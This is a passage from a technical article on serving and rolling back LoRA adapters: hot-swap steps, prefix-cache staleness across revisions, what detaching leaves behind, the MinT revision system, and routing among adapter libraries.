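1. Load. The server reads the new weights and settings into CPU memory. Any signature check belongs immediately before this step.
2. Check. The software compares the rank, target modules and matrix shapes with the space it has reserved, and the declared base with the one in memory.
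3. Pad. If the adapter's rank is below the reserved rank, the software fills the difference with zeros.
4. Replace. The server copies the new factors into the GPU slot that held the old ones.
5. Redirect. New requests go to revision 7. Requests already in progress can finish on revision 6 only if the server keeps both revisions in memory for a while.

The operator may have to do part of step 2. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* describes a field for the base model's name, but the field is mainly used to display the adapter's parent in a list of models. Shape checks can also miss errors. Adapters for mixture-of-experts models come in two layouts, and a server set up to accept both relies on the caller to declare which one an adapter uses. If the caller declares the wrong layout, the adapter loads without an error and the output is garbage.

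Padding an adapter to a higher rank doesn't change its delta, because adding columns of zeros to B and matching rows of zeros to A leaves BA the same. But the scale s = α/r still has to use the original rank. With α = 32 and rank 16, s is 2. Software that recomputed s from a padded rank of 64 would get 0.5 and run the adapter at a quarter of its strength.

A swap also has to reach every part of a distributed server. When SGLang splits attention work across GPUs by request, it counts a load as successful only if every worker reports success. After a partial failure, the operator has to unload that adapter name everywhere before trying again.

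#### Why compiled models need the maximum rank in advance

Many servers speed up the model by compiling it into GPU code for tensors of particular shapes. Loading an adapter of rank 16 into a slot compiled for rank 8 forces the software to compile again, which slows the swap. Reserving the largest rank from the start avoids this, because every adapter can be padded to the same shape. Some servers also record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it, which requires fixed shapes too. vLLM's *lora utils* sets up dummy adapters before each recording so that the recording includes the adapter's operations.

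Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* tells users to declare the maximum rank before loading the first adapter or compiling the model. The default is 128. The model may still need recompiling if a new adapter covers more layers than the first one, so the guide recommends loading the adapter with the most layers first. This kind of hot-swapping works only for LoRA adapters.

Reserving space for a higher rank than any adapter uses wastes memory. For adapters of ranks 16, 32 and 64, vLLM's guide recommends setting the maximum rank to 64, not 256. SGLang infers the maximum rank and target modules from the adapters it gets at startup, so an operator who expects to load larger ones later has to declare both explicitly.

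#### Warnings about run-time loading

vLLM leaves run-time loading off by default. Its guide warns that the feature has security risks and doesn't belong in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment. Optional plugins go further and fetch an adapter when a request names one that the server hasn't loaded. The guide calls remote downloads of this kind insecure.

The warning makes sense, because anyone who can call the loading command can change how the model behaves. In the guide's examples, the command includes a name and a file path but no digest, so an operator who relies on signed adapters has to verify each one before loading it.

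### Cached keys and values belong to one revision

As a model processes text, each attention layer computes a key and a value for every token. The layer compares each later token with the earlier keys and uses the result to weight the earlier values. The earlier keys and values don't change as the text grows, so the server stores them in the key-value cache. With prefix caching, the server also reuses them for new requests that begin with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions.

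An adapter changes the cached keys and values. If it covers the key matrix, each key becomes Wx + sB(Ax). If it covers only other matrices, it still changes the layer's output, which changes the keys and values in later layers. *CacheReforge* (2026) therefore treats a cache entry as valid only for the text and the adapter version that produced it. It also explains that adding the difference between two adapter versions to the stored keys and values generally won't repair them, because the inputs to the later layers have changed as well.

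vLLM divides cached text into blocks and finds them by hash. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the hash covers the block's tokens, the hash of the block before it and some extra values, including an identifier for the adapter. In the source code as of August 2026, vLLM uses the adapter's name as that identifier. Nothing in the hash depends on the adapter's weights, settings or revision number. vLLM also treats two adapters with the same name as equal, and it requires each adapter to have a unique numeric ID but doesn't enforce this.

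Here is how a swap under an unchanged name could go wrong:

1. At 10:00, the name `support` refers to revision 6, which has α = 2. A request arrives that begins with the company's standard instructions. For one of the tokens, the input to the key matrix is (3, 1). With the first adapter in the table above, the key is (11, 14), and the server caches it.
2. At 10:05, the operator loads revision 7 in place, still under the name `support`. It has the same factors but α = 4.
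3. At 10:06, another request arrives with the same instructions. The text and the name both match, so the server finds the cached key (11, 14) and reuses it. Revision 7 would have produced (15, 22).
4. The server processes the rest of the request with revision 7.

The answer comes from an untested mixture of two revisions, although the server's records would show revision 7 in use. Rolling back to revision 6 could cause the same problem in reverse, with results from the faulty revision remaining afterward.

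vLLM's guide to in-place loading doesn't mention the cache. The example therefore shows a risk that follows from how the hash works, not a confirmed bug. But the guide recommends in-place loading for reinforcement learning, where adapters change constantly under one name, and that is where stale entries would do the most damage.

vLLM did have a closely related bug when updating a model's full weights. It can keep cache blocks in an external store called Mooncake, but its reset command cleared only the local cache, so the next request could read results computed with the old weights. aoshen02 (2026) called this a "silent stale-cache correctness hole" and fixed it in *Wire reset_cache cascade end-to-end*, which vLLM's maintainers merged in May 2026.

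SGLang seems to have changed how it handles prefix caching with adapters. A June 2025 example in SGLang's *LoRA Serving* starts the server with prefix caching turned off. This is safe, but the server has to process shared text again for every request. A set of unofficial notes, *SGLang RadixCache & Memory Management*, describes a later design that adds a field to the cache key to keep adapters separate. Whether this also separates revisions of an adapter depends on what the software puts in that field.

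The simplest protection is to give each revision its own name, such as `support-r7`. The hashes then differ, and a small table in front of the server can send requests for `support` to the current revision. vLLM also accepts a "cache salt", text that a request can add to the hash of its first block. Each block's hash includes the previous block's hash, so the salt changes the hashes of all later blocks too. The salt is meant to keep customers' caches separate, but an operator could use the adapter's digest as the salt. The remaining option is to clear every cache, including external ones, at each swap.

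### Keeping a cache through a swap

All of these protections leave the new revision with an empty cache, and refilling it takes noticeable time for a long conversation. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LiveLoRA* for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on an NVIDIA H200. Reprocessing a history took 41 milliseconds for 2,000 tokens and 919 milliseconds for about 32,000. A server has to do this for every open conversation.

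*LOCAL* (2026) describes a way to process the most common prompt openings with a new adapter before it goes live. The server does this in idle GPU time while the old adapter is still answering requests, and it keeps the results private until the switch.

Huang and colleagues avoid most of the work by restricting the adapter. They adapt only the model's last block, and for keys and values they fix A and let only B change between versions. The frozen lower blocks then give the last block the same input u under every version. The server saves Wu and the short vector Au for each token, and after an update it computes the new key as

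Wu + sB_new(Au).

It does the same for values and then runs only the latest token through the last block again. In exact arithmetic, this gives the same predictions as reprocessing the whole history. It took about 18 milliseconds at 32,000 tokens, about 51 times faster than reprocessing. For 32 conversations of 8,000 tokens each, it was 69 times faster.

The overall saving is much smaller, because generating new tokens takes most of the time and storing the extra numbers slows it slightly. In a separate test, each token took about 0.8% longer than on a server that had the same safeguards but didn't store those numbers. With 8,000 tokens of history, total time fell by 16% when the adapter changed every 32 tokens and by 4% when it changed every 128, with no saving when it changed around every 600. For an adapter that changes once a day, reprocessing takes less total time, so it is the better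 choice unless keeping the pause at the swap short matters more.

Huang and colleagues used random updates and didn't test how well such a restricted adapter learns. It may not match full fine-tuning, since Thinking Machines found that LoRA did so only with adapters on all the layers.

Other designs share one cache among several adapters. *ForkKV* (2026) and *LRAgent* (2026) split cached results into a base part, Wx, and a small adapter part, Ax, which the server expands with B when needed. With a width of 1,024 and rank 16, the base part is 64 times as large as the adapter part, so sharing it saves a lot of memory. Sharing the base part is exact when x is the same for all the adapters. In later layers x usually differs, so sharing it becomes an approximation.

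An even simpler approach is to let an ordinary LoRA adapter read the base model's cache unchanged. In *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (2026), this clearly lowered a maths adapter's scores. Fitting a linear map to translate the base's keys and values for the adapter did not improve task scores.

### Adapters that are active for only part of the text

#### Only while the model reads the prompt

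Lanpouthakoun and colleagues apply the adapter during prefill and drop it for decoding, where it adds the most overhead. The adapter still affects the answer because the base model generates each token using keys and values that the adapter helped produce. The researchers tried this with LoRA and with ReFT, which adds a low-rank correction to the vectors passing between layers and leaves the weight matrices unchanged.

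With 512 adapters on Llama 3.1 70B, the prompt-only version of LoRA had 1.87 times the throughput of ordinary LoRA, and the prompt-only version of ReFT had 1.9 times. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 1.83 and 2.21. The LoRA adapters in these tests had rank 1.

The loss in accuracy varies. After supervised training of the 8-billion-parameter base model, prompt-only LoRA averaged 46.5 on three benchmarks at rank 1, compared with 49.6 for ordinary LoRA. At rank 64, the averages were 49.6 and 49.7. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues report no statistically significant difference across all their supervised comparisons (p = 0.083). But the prompt-only version scored lower in seven of eight comparisons on this larger model, so a small loss seems likely.

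After reinforcement learning, the LoRA results for the same model were erratic. Each cell gives the prompt-only score first and the ordinary LoRA score second.

| Test | No adapter | Rank 1 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24.8 | 58.8 / 67.0 | 62.2 / 53.5 | 60.3 / 64.7 |
| MATH | 17.1 | 14.6 / 14.9 | 13.9 / 17.1 | 16.7 / 16.5 |
| HumanEval | 37.2 | 37.8 / 37.2 | 41.5 / 50.0 | 34.8 / 25.6 |

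Across all the reinforcement learning runs, including those with ReFT and a smaller Qwen model, prompt-only adapters scored 2.04 points lower on average, a statistically significant difference. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues say the two kinds of adapter score similarly on MATH, but this is weak evidence for LoRA on this model because neither kind beat the model with no adapter. GSM8K is more informative because training clearly helped there, and prompt-only LoRA scored 4 to 9 points lower in five of the six comparisons across the two models.

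Lanpouthakoun and colleagues tested whether the adapter's influence fades over a long answer by asking for texts of up to 20,000 tokens. The model kept to the requested length as well with prompt-only LoRA as with ordinary LoRA. With prompt-only ReFT it wrote far too much, often reaching the 32,000-token limit.

These adapters make stale cache entries a more serious problem. Their whole effect on an answer passes through the cache, so if the server reused a full prompt's entries from revision 6, revision 7 would have almost no effect.

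#### Only after the context

Activated LoRA keeps the adapter off while the model reads the context and switches it on when a particular sequence of tokens invokes it. The keys and values for the earlier text are therefore the same as the base model's, so the adapter can use the base model's cache without approximation. For example, the adapter might check an answer at the end of a long conversation that the base model has already processed.

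*Activated LoRA* (2025) compares how much work its method and ordinary LoRA need before the adapter's first token. With T cached tokens and N new ones, the work grows in proportion to T × N for Activated LoRA and (T + N)² for ordinary LoRA. For 8,000 cached tokens and 100 new ones, those expressions equal 800,000 and about 66 million. These figures describe how attention computation grows and aren't measured times, but they show why the method suits short tasks on long texts.

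*Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) describes how to add the method to vLLM. The main change is to leave the adapter's identifier out of the hash, so that the base model and the activated adapters can share cache blocks for the context. Swapping an adapter also takes less computation, because the context's cache stays valid and only the entries computed after activation depend on the adapter's revision.

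The restriction may reduce accuracy somewhat, since the adapter can't change how the model processes the context. *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* lists as future work a comparison with ordinary LoRA at matched quality, including the training settings.

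## Detaching an adapter and rolling back to an earlier revision

If the base weights are unchanged, leaving out the term sB(Ax) restores the base model exactly. The server doesn't subtract anything from the weights, so detaching the adapter introduces no rounding error. To roll back from revision 7 of an adapter to revision 6, the server replaces revision 7's term with revision 6's and leaves the base weights as they are.

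This guarantee holds only for adapters whose entire effect comes from that term. Some adapter files also contain other trained parts, and some kinds of training change values outside the adapter that may not be saved in its file.

### Commands for detaching

Hugging Face's LoRA guide describes several ways to detach an adapter in PEFT. `disable_adapter` switches adapters off for one block of code. `delete_adapter` discards a named adapter, and `unload` removes all the LoRA layers and returns the base model. `unload` doesn't work in place, so a program has to use the model it returns. In a batch that mixes adapters, a request with the adapter name `__base__` runs without an adapter.

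None of these commands helps after `merge_and_unload`, which leaves an ordinary model with no adapter to disable. A partial merge is harder to notice, but the status command described in Hugging Face's *Troubleshooting* lists the active and merged adapters and reports "irregular" if an adapter is merged into some matrices but not others. Such a model will probably give wrong outputs, and Hugging Face recommends reloading the base and the adapter from their files.

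### What detaching can leave behind

#### Trained biases

Many layers add the same vector, called a bias, to every output. PEFT normally leaves biases unchanged, but a trainer can update them along with the adapter. Hugging Face warns that such a model won't match the base model even with the adapter disabled.

Suppose the layer with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) also has a bias of (1, 0), so that the input (3, 1) gives (8, 6). Training adds the usual adapter and changes the bias to (1.5, 0). Switching off the low-rank term then gives (8.5, 6), and getting back to (8, 6) also requires restoring the original bias. An operator can check for this before loading the adapter by reading the `bias` field in the settings file, where any value other than `none` means that detaching the adapter isn't enough to restore the base model.

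#### Retrained layers and new tokens

A trainer can also list whole layers to retrain and save with the adapter, such as the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token. For Mistral-7B this matrix has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about 262 megabytes at 16 bits per number. PEFT keeps the retrained copy next to the original layer, so disabling the adapter restores the original. vLLM rejects such adapters, and an operator who works around this by copying the retrained layer into the served model changes the base, so removing the adapter no longer restores the original layer.

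In some models the embedding matrix and the output layer share weights, so overwriting one changes the other. PEFT can keep the adapter's updates to the two layers identical, but this setting is off by default.

Adding tokens to the vocabulary can change the shape of the base's embedding matrix. A trainer might add two tokens to mark the start and end of a reasoning passage, and train only their two rows. PEFT can save just those rows, but the operator first has to enlarge the base's embedding matrix as the trainer did, unless it already has spare rows.

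Detaching the adapter leaves the extra rows in place. The model still scores the new tokens, and because probabilities must add up to 1, every old token becomes slightly less likely. With two equally likely tokens, adding a third with the same score lowers the first two from 50% to 33% each. The effect is normally far smaller in a vocabulary of 32,000, but the model's probabilities no longer match the base's exactly. Restoring an exact match requires the original matrices and tokenizer.

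#### Router biases in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has a router that scores the experts for each token and picks the highest-scoring ones. Some models add a small bias to each expert's score to spread tokens more evenly across the experts. If a token scores 0.50 for expert A and 0.48 for expert B, raising B's bias by 0.03 sends the token to B instead.

In Megatron Bridge, NVIDIA's training library, the router's biases keep changing during adapter training even though the router's weights are frozen. The biases are buffers, stored numbers that a program updates by some rule other than gradient descent, so checking only that the weights are frozen would miss the change. Removing the low-rank factors doesn't restore the original biases, and the resulting model sends some tokens to different experts than the base model would.

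#### Changes made before training

Like PiSSA and OLoRA, a variant called LoRA-GA subtracts a low-rank matrix from the base before training. It computes this matrix from gradients estimated on 64 to 128 batches of training data. The conversion for PiSSA also works for LoRA-GA. Other initialisations leave the base unchanged. MiCA, for example, takes B from the weakest directions of the base matrix, freezes B, and starts A at zero, so the adapter initially has no effect that would need to be subtracted.

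### What a saved revision can lack

Rolling back also means returning to an earlier revision, and its file may not hold everything that training changed.

Megatron Bridge, for example, now saves router biases with the adapter, but its older checkpoints may omit them, and they can't be reconstructed from the adapter's weights. The loader for inference and merging rejects a checkpoint without them. The loader for resuming training can be set to accept one and keep the base model's biases, but NVIDIA says this doesn't recover the trained router exactly. Exporting the adapter alone to Hugging Face's format also drops the biases. NVIDIA advises merging the adapter and exporting the full model instead, so the only complete export for these models doesn't keep the adapter separate.

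Batch normalisation causes a similar problem, mostly in image models. Its layers keep running averages of the data they see in training, and PEFT doesn't save these with the adapter by default. A reloaded adapter then runs with the base model's old averages and gives slightly different outputs than it did before it was saved.

A missing classification head has a larger effect. The head is an output layer that the software adds to turn a language model into a classifier, and it starts with random weights that are then trained. If the trainer doesn't list the head for saving, each reload creates a new random one, and Hugging Face describes the results as "completely different". A trainer can catch all three faults by loading each new revision onto a fresh copy of the base and comparing its outputs with those from the end of training.

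### Testing that the base came back

An operator can test detachment in five steps:

1. Hash every tensor of the base in memory, including the buffers, together with its name, shape and number format.
2. Run a fixed set of prompts and save the logits, which are the model's raw scores for every possible next token.
3. Attach the adapter and run the prompts again. The logits should change. If they don't, the adapter isn't working and the test proves nothing.
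4. Detach the adapter and clear the cached keys and values.
5. Hash the tensors and run the prompts once more. Every bit should match the first results.

The hash has to cover the base's tensors, not the whole model object, because PEFT wraps the model in extra layers and adds a prefix to the tensor names. Clearing the cache matters because the prompts are the same each time. With prefix caching on, the last run could reuse keys and values from the first and match it even if something had changed.

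The hash and the logits catch different faults:

| What remains after detaching | Does the hash catch it? | Do the logits catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| A trained bias | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Extra token rows | Yes | Yes, there are extra scores |
| A changed router bias | Only if it covers buffers | Only if a test token goes to a different expert |
| DoRA magnitudes still switched on | No, they are outside the base | Yes |
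| Cached results from the adapter | No | Only if the test reads that cache |

#### Making the logits comparable

Two runs of an unchanged model can give slightly different logits. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100 because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. On a GPU, the order can depend on how many other requests are in the batch.

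vLLM doesn't guarantee reproducible results by default, because doing so would slow it down. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a setting, still in beta, that makes outputs independent of the batch. It also fixes the order of additions in the adapter's own arithmetic. When multiplying by A, vLLM splits the sum into eight fixed pieces and adds them in the same order every time, instead of in whatever order the GPU finishes them.

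Even then, according to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, results match only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM. Logits saved before an upgrade therefore can't be used for an exact comparison afterward, though the hash of the weights remains valid. Starting the server with the same adapter settings for every run is also safest, since a server without adapter support may use different GPU programs.

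SGLang also has a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of about 34%, compared with 61.5% for the Thinking Machines code the mode builds on. An operator can avoid most of this slowdown by using the mode only for the test.

### MinT: a service built around adapter revisions

Mind Lab's *MinT* (2026) describes a system for training adapters by reinforcement learning and serving them from a shared base. Its base models stay in GPU memory, and only adapters move between training and serving. Mind Lab has run it with models of up to about a trillion parameters.

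#### Policy records and adapter revisions

MinT keeps the adapter that runs apart from the information needed to manage it. An adapter revision is a snapshot exported at one training step, in the layout that the serving engine expects. It never changes after export. A policy record is the lasting entry for one trained behaviour. It includes:

- the base version, rank and target modules
- the latest training checkpoint, with the optimiser's running averages
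- the sample answers kept for later training
- every revision exported so far

Training can continue while users stay on an older revision, so rolling back the served adapter doesn't roll back the trainer. If revision 7 is faulty and training continues from the same checkpoint, revision 8 will probably inherit the fault. Restarting properly from revision 6 requires the training checkpoint from that point, because the exported revision has the factors but not the optimiser's averages. Only one training session can write to a record at a time, so a second branch gets its own record.

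#### Compatibility and visibility

Before the serving engine accepts a revision, MinT compares the revision's base model family, target modules, rank and tensor layout with the model in memory. Checking the family alone might not catch a mismatch like the earlier one between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The policy record includes the base version, so an operator could make the check stricter, ideally by comparing digests.

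MinT makes a new revision visible only after writing all of the revision's files and then recording an entry that names them. If a worker crashes between those two steps, the files exist but no request can select them. The client can try again, and a cleanup job can delete the unused files. This write order prevents a server from loading a partial adapter and ensures that every listed revision is complete and can be rolled back to. Completed revisions survive a restart of the service.

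#### Which revision produced a result

Users request a policy by name, and MinT matches the name to a specific revision before running the request. It reports each test score with the revision, base model, target modules, prompt-formatting software, scorer and serving path. It also compares the adapter loaded on its own with the adapter served from the shared base, so that the effects of a loading fault aren't mistaken for the adapter's quality.

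In one experiment, coding agents searched for better training recipes for a legal benchmark and screened candidates with a quick test. Version 11 set a new record on the quick test but scored 0.4858 on the full benchmark, below version 10's 0.4889, so Mind Lab rejected it. The difference is tiny, but the case shows why each score must be tied to a fixed revision.

Training and serving can produce different calculations even when they use the same named revision. In mixture-of-experts models, small numerical differences can send the same token to different experts in training and in serving. MinT saves the experts chosen for each token and reuses them in training where it can. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, mismatched routes averaged 0.0097% without this step and 0.0013% with it. Some newer models also select which earlier tokens to attend to, and MinT can't yet replay every such choice.

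#### Size and speed

Mind Lab compared loading an adapter with the usual alternative of building a merged checkpoint and loading that:

| | Qwen3-4B, adapter | Qwen3-4B, merged | Qwen3-30B, adapter | Qwen3-30B, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File size | 252 MiB | 8.06 GB | 1.69 GB | 61.1 GB |
| Time to prepare | 0.036 s | 71.8 s | 46.5 s | 402 s |
| Time for the first request | 4.1 s | 55.7 s | 117 s | 156 s |
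| Later speed, tokens per second | 15.6 | 20.6 | 5.7 | 6.9 |

On the small model, preparation was about 2,000 times faster with the adapter. The whole step, including text generation, was 18.3 times faster on the small model and 2.85 times faster on the large one. The merged models then generated text faster, but by these figures the merged 4-billion-parameter model would need to produce roughly 8,000 tokens to make up for its slower start.

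These figures probably overstate the adapter's advantage for a rollback. An operator who has kept the previous merged checkpoint doesn't have to rebuild it, so it is fairer to compare the first requests, which took 4.1 seconds with the adapter and 55.7 seconds with the merged checkpoint. The difference in storage is more lasting. Keeping one revision a day for a year would take about 96 gigabytes as adapters of this size and 2.9 terabytes as merged checkpoints.

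#### A million revisions

Mind Lab built a catalogue of 1,000,000 rank-1 adapters for the 30-billion-parameter model to show that the system could manage a very large number of revisions. The build took 38.5 hours, with no reported errors. That is about seven adapters a second, so the catalogue presumably does not contain a million separately trained behaviours.

Mind Lab then audited 256 of them, spread over all 100 parts of the catalogue, and could open and read every one. Even with no failures in the sample, about 1% of the catalogue, or some 10,000 adapters, could still be unreadable. The audit tested only whether the files were readable, not what the adapters did.

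One serving engine held at most 550 adapters in CPU memory, and the tests put up to 64 different adapters in a single batch. An old revision is therefore likely to be on disk when someone needs it, and loading it for the first time is slow. When 16 requests arrived for 16 unloaded adapters, the engine loaded them one at a time, and the requests waited between 1.4 and 23.3 seconds. With 64 adapters, the slowest 5% of requests took about 200 seconds or more, compared with 21 seconds when the adapters were already in memory.

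Much of the delay came from the file layout. Each adapter was only 111 megabytes but consisted of 37,248 separate tensors. Packing them into 672 tensors cut the engine's loading time from about 1.4 seconds to 0.16.

Loading new adapters also slowed down requests for other ones. Registering 16 adapters took less than two seconds, but when users called them straight away, the slowest 5% of requests for adapters already in use waited at least 21 seconds for a first token, up from at least 0.5 seconds. MinT now loads new adapters gradually in the background and shows them to users only when they are ready. In a test with 32 new adapters, this avoided all waits over 20 seconds for existing users, but the background loading took 409 seconds. The fastest version Mind Lab tried took 218 seconds but caused 23 waits of over 20 seconds.

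Mind Lab lists rollback among MinT's uses, but the paper reports no rollback experiment and no recovery from a real failure. The loading tests suggest how long a rollback might take, and the old revision is likely to be complete because of the visibility rule. The paper doesn't test how well operators notice a fault, choose the right revision and switch under pressure.

### A rollback, step by step

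Suppose a company has moved its `support` adapter to revision 7, and an hour later finds that it is giving customers wrong refund terms. Revision 6 worked well. The rollback could go like this:

1. Name the target. The operator selects revision 6 by its digest, stops automatic publishing, and checks that the base in memory is the one revision 6 was trained on. If the server refuses old revisions as a defence against replay attacks, the owner signs a statement allowing this one.
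2. Warm it. The server loads revision 6 under its own name, `support-r6`, and runs a few test prompts, including one about refunds. Revision 7 is still answering customers at this point. If its answers are dangerous and not merely wrong, the operator should take it offline first.
3. Redirect new requests. The operator points the name `support` at `support-r6` on every server.
4. Deal with running requests. They can finish on revision 7, or the operator can cancel them and start them again on revision 6. For wrong refund terms, cancelling is better. Switching revisions halfway through an answer would mix the two.
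5. Clear dependent caches. The operator deletes revision 7's cached keys and values, including any in external stores, and any complete answers saved for reuse. Entries that revision 6 made under its own name are still valid.
6. Record the change. The operator writes down both digests, the time of the switch on each server, the reason, and who approved it. Revision 7 goes on the list of withdrawn digests, with a copy kept for investigation.

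Keeping revision 6 in memory for a few days after the move to revision 7 would make the warming step almost instant, and a small adapter takes up little memory.

If no earlier revision is good, the operator can detach the adapter and serve the base alone. This option is always available, but it can be unsafe because the base may lack refusals or company rules that only the adapter had learned. The operator also needs to be careful when another adapter was trained on top of the faulty one. Rolling back a merged update is harder and may not be exact without a saved copy of the base.

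#### Finding what the faulty revision produced

The company now needs to know which customers got answers from revision 7. The time of the switch isn't quite enough to tell. If `support` was switched from revision 7 to revision 6 at 14:05:00, a request that began at 14:04:58 and finished at 14:05:20 still ran on revision 7. With a log that stores only the name and the finishing time, the company would wrongly attribute that request to revision 6.

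The server should therefore log the adapter's digest when it translates the name, along with the request's identifier, the base digest and the software version. A long conversation needs an entry for each answer, because the revision may change between messages. Logging the cache key would also help to find answers that reused results from another revision.

The rollback restores the weights, but revision 7's wrong answers are still in customers' inboxes and conversation histories, and perhaps in stored memories or in data collected for training revision 8. The company has to use the log to find and correct them.

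## Libraries of adapters as a way to keep learning

A deployed model usually has more than one thing to learn. The company with the `support` adapter might add a product in March, new refund rules in June and another language in September. It could keep training the same adapter, or it could build a library by freezing each adapter when it is finished and training a new one for the next task. The library can also have separate adapters for different periods or users, so that deleting one removes what the model learned from a particular month or customer.

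The main argument for a library is that a single adapter forgets earlier tasks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, trained T5-large, a text model from Google, on 15 language tasks one after another. With one adapter throughout, average accuracy across all the tasks ended at 1.6%. Training a new adapter for each task, with the old ones frozen, raised this to 61.2%. Separate models, each fine-tuned on one task, averaged 78.1%.

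Even a short sequence of training runs on one adapter can do severe damage. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) describes three successive runs on the same LoRA matrices in a model for text and images. One run did no harm when it started from the base model, but it destroyed the model's text ability when it started from a text adapter. The model could no longer produce a word of English, though it still generated images in the style it had learned.

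Tasks compete for an adapter's limited capacity even when it learns them all at once instead of one after another. In *Open Vision Banana*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter to estimate depth in images and to label their contents. During the longest training run, a depth score rose from 0.278 to 0.497 while a labelling score fell from 0.386 to 0.298.

### Selecting, routing and summing

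A library needs a rule for choosing which adapters to use on each request. The three main options differ in how far the effects of removing an adapter spread.

| | What runs | Requests affected by removing an adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting | One adapter per request | Only those that would have used it |
| Routing | A few adapters, chosen by request, layer or token | All those that used it anywhere, even with a small weight |
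| Summing | A fixed weighted sum of adapters | All |

The first row assumes that the software scores each adapter separately. Taking away an adapter that didn't win then leaves the winner the same.

### Selecting one adapter: COLA

Mandivarapu (2025), in *COLA*, stores each adapter in compressed form and rebuilds it on demand.

1. The trainer trains a LoRA adapter for the new task and flattens its factors into one long list of numbers.
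2. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it, reduces the list to 50 numbers. The system keeps these and the half of the network that does the rebuilding, and discards the adapter.
3. If a request comes with a task label, the system rebuilds that task's adapter and attaches it.
4. If there is no label, the system rebuilds every adapter, runs the request through the model with each one, and picks the adapter with the lowest perplexity.

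Perplexity is low when the model assigns a high probability to the text. An adapter that gives every token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives every token 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. Choosing the adapter with the lowest perplexity requires no trained selector, but it takes one pass through the model for each stored adapter.

Mandivarapu tested COLA with GPT-2 on dialogue tasks such as booking restaurants:

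| Method | Correct intent | Fully correct dialogue state | Slot errors (lower is better) | BLEU (text quality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on each task in turn | 5.1% | 8.9% | 50.8% | 7.5 |
| The same, replaying old examples | 82.4% | 30.3% | 16.1% | 17.9 |
| COLA | 89.9% | 34.9% | 32.6% | 16.3 |
| Training on all tasks together | 93.5% | 47.3% | 11.5% | 22.5 |

Mandivarapu writes that COLA consistently beats earlier methods, but replay made half as many slot errors and had a slightly higher BLEU score. The results also don't include uncompressed adapters, so readers can't tell how much the compression worsens performance.

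Compression complicates auditing because the rebuilt adapter differs from the one the trainer produced. Mandivarapu stops training the autoencoder at a similarity of 0.99. If that means cosine similarity, which the training objective uses, the rebuilt weight vector can still differ from the original by about 14% of the original's length. A signature on the trained adapter won't verify the rebuilt one, so an evaluator has to test and sign the rebuilt version. The network that rebuilds the adapter also needs a digest, because if it trains further as new tasks arrive, the same 50 numbers may produce a different adapter.

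### Routing among several: LoRAWeaver

*LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) routes requests without training a router. Its library for LLaMA-2-7B has 48 public adapters of rank 6, each for one language task. Each adapter covers the query and value matrices in 32 layers, a total of 64 matrices.

The method first computes a reference vector, called a prototype, for every adapter at every matrix. It runs 20 examples from the adapter's training data through the base model, averages the vectors that enter the matrix, multiplies the average by BA, and scales the result to length 1. The prototype is the direction in which the adapter normally changes that matrix's output.

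For each request, the software then does the following:

1. It runs the request through the base once and averages the token vectors entering each matrix.
2. It multiplies that average by each adapter's BA and scales the result to length 1.
3. It scores each adapter by the cosine similarity between this result and the adapter's prototype.
4. It keeps the three highest-scoring adapters at that matrix. Other matrices may use a different three.
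5. It turns the three scores into weights that add up to 1, using a softmax. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and a sharpness setting of 10, the weights are about 72%, 27% and 1%.
6. It adds the weighted adapter outputs to Wx for every token, with the same weights until the answer is complete.

D Souza and colleagues tested this on 2,395 questions from the 48 tasks. They also ran a version in which the router could not use the adapter trained on the question's own task.

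| Average score | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own adapter, chosen by hand | 58.2 | 62.7 |
| LoRAWeaver | 50.2 | 56.9 |
| LoRARetriever, which uses a trained selector | 52.1 | 54.6 |
| LoRAWeaver, own adapter withheld | 47.7 | 54.5 |
| LoRARetriever, own adapter withheld | 46.0 | 47.0 |

If the operator knows which task a request belongs to, using that task's adapter is clearly better on average than routing, though routing does better on some tasks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 70 with routing and 66 with the ARC-Challenge adapter.

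The direction of an adapter's response was much more useful than its size for choosing adapters. Ranking adapters by the size of their response lowered the smaller model's average by 13.3 points. Choosing adapters once for the whole network also did worse than choosing them separately at each matrix. Scoring 48 adapters added about 0.29 seconds per request on an NVIDIA L40S, and this time grows in proportion to the size of the library.

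#### Routing each token

*MoLoRA* (Shah and Wagle, 2026), from Microsoft, chooses adapters separately for each token. A request to write code that solves an equation can use a maths adapter for some tokens and a code adapter for others. A small trained network scores the adapters from each token's vector and mixes the best few. With four rank-32 adapters, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 beat the 8-billion-parameter version on four reasoning tests, by 14 points on GSM8K, 8 on MATH, 2.5 on BBH and 2.1 on GPQA.

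These gains may come more from the specialised training than from the routing, because the larger model in the comparison had no such adapters. The learned router also only matched assigning the best adapter to each domain by hand. Shah and Wagle say users can add an ability just by loading another adapter. But their router has one output per adapter, so a fifth adapter would need a fifth output and some training for it. D Souza and colleagues make this objection to trained routers in general.

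### Summing: n adapters in one

The identity for summing two plain LoRA adapters extends to any number of them, with a weight for each:

w₁s₁B₁A₁ + … + wₙsₙBₙAₙ = [w₁s₁B₁ … wₙsₙBₙ] × [A₁; …; Aₙ]

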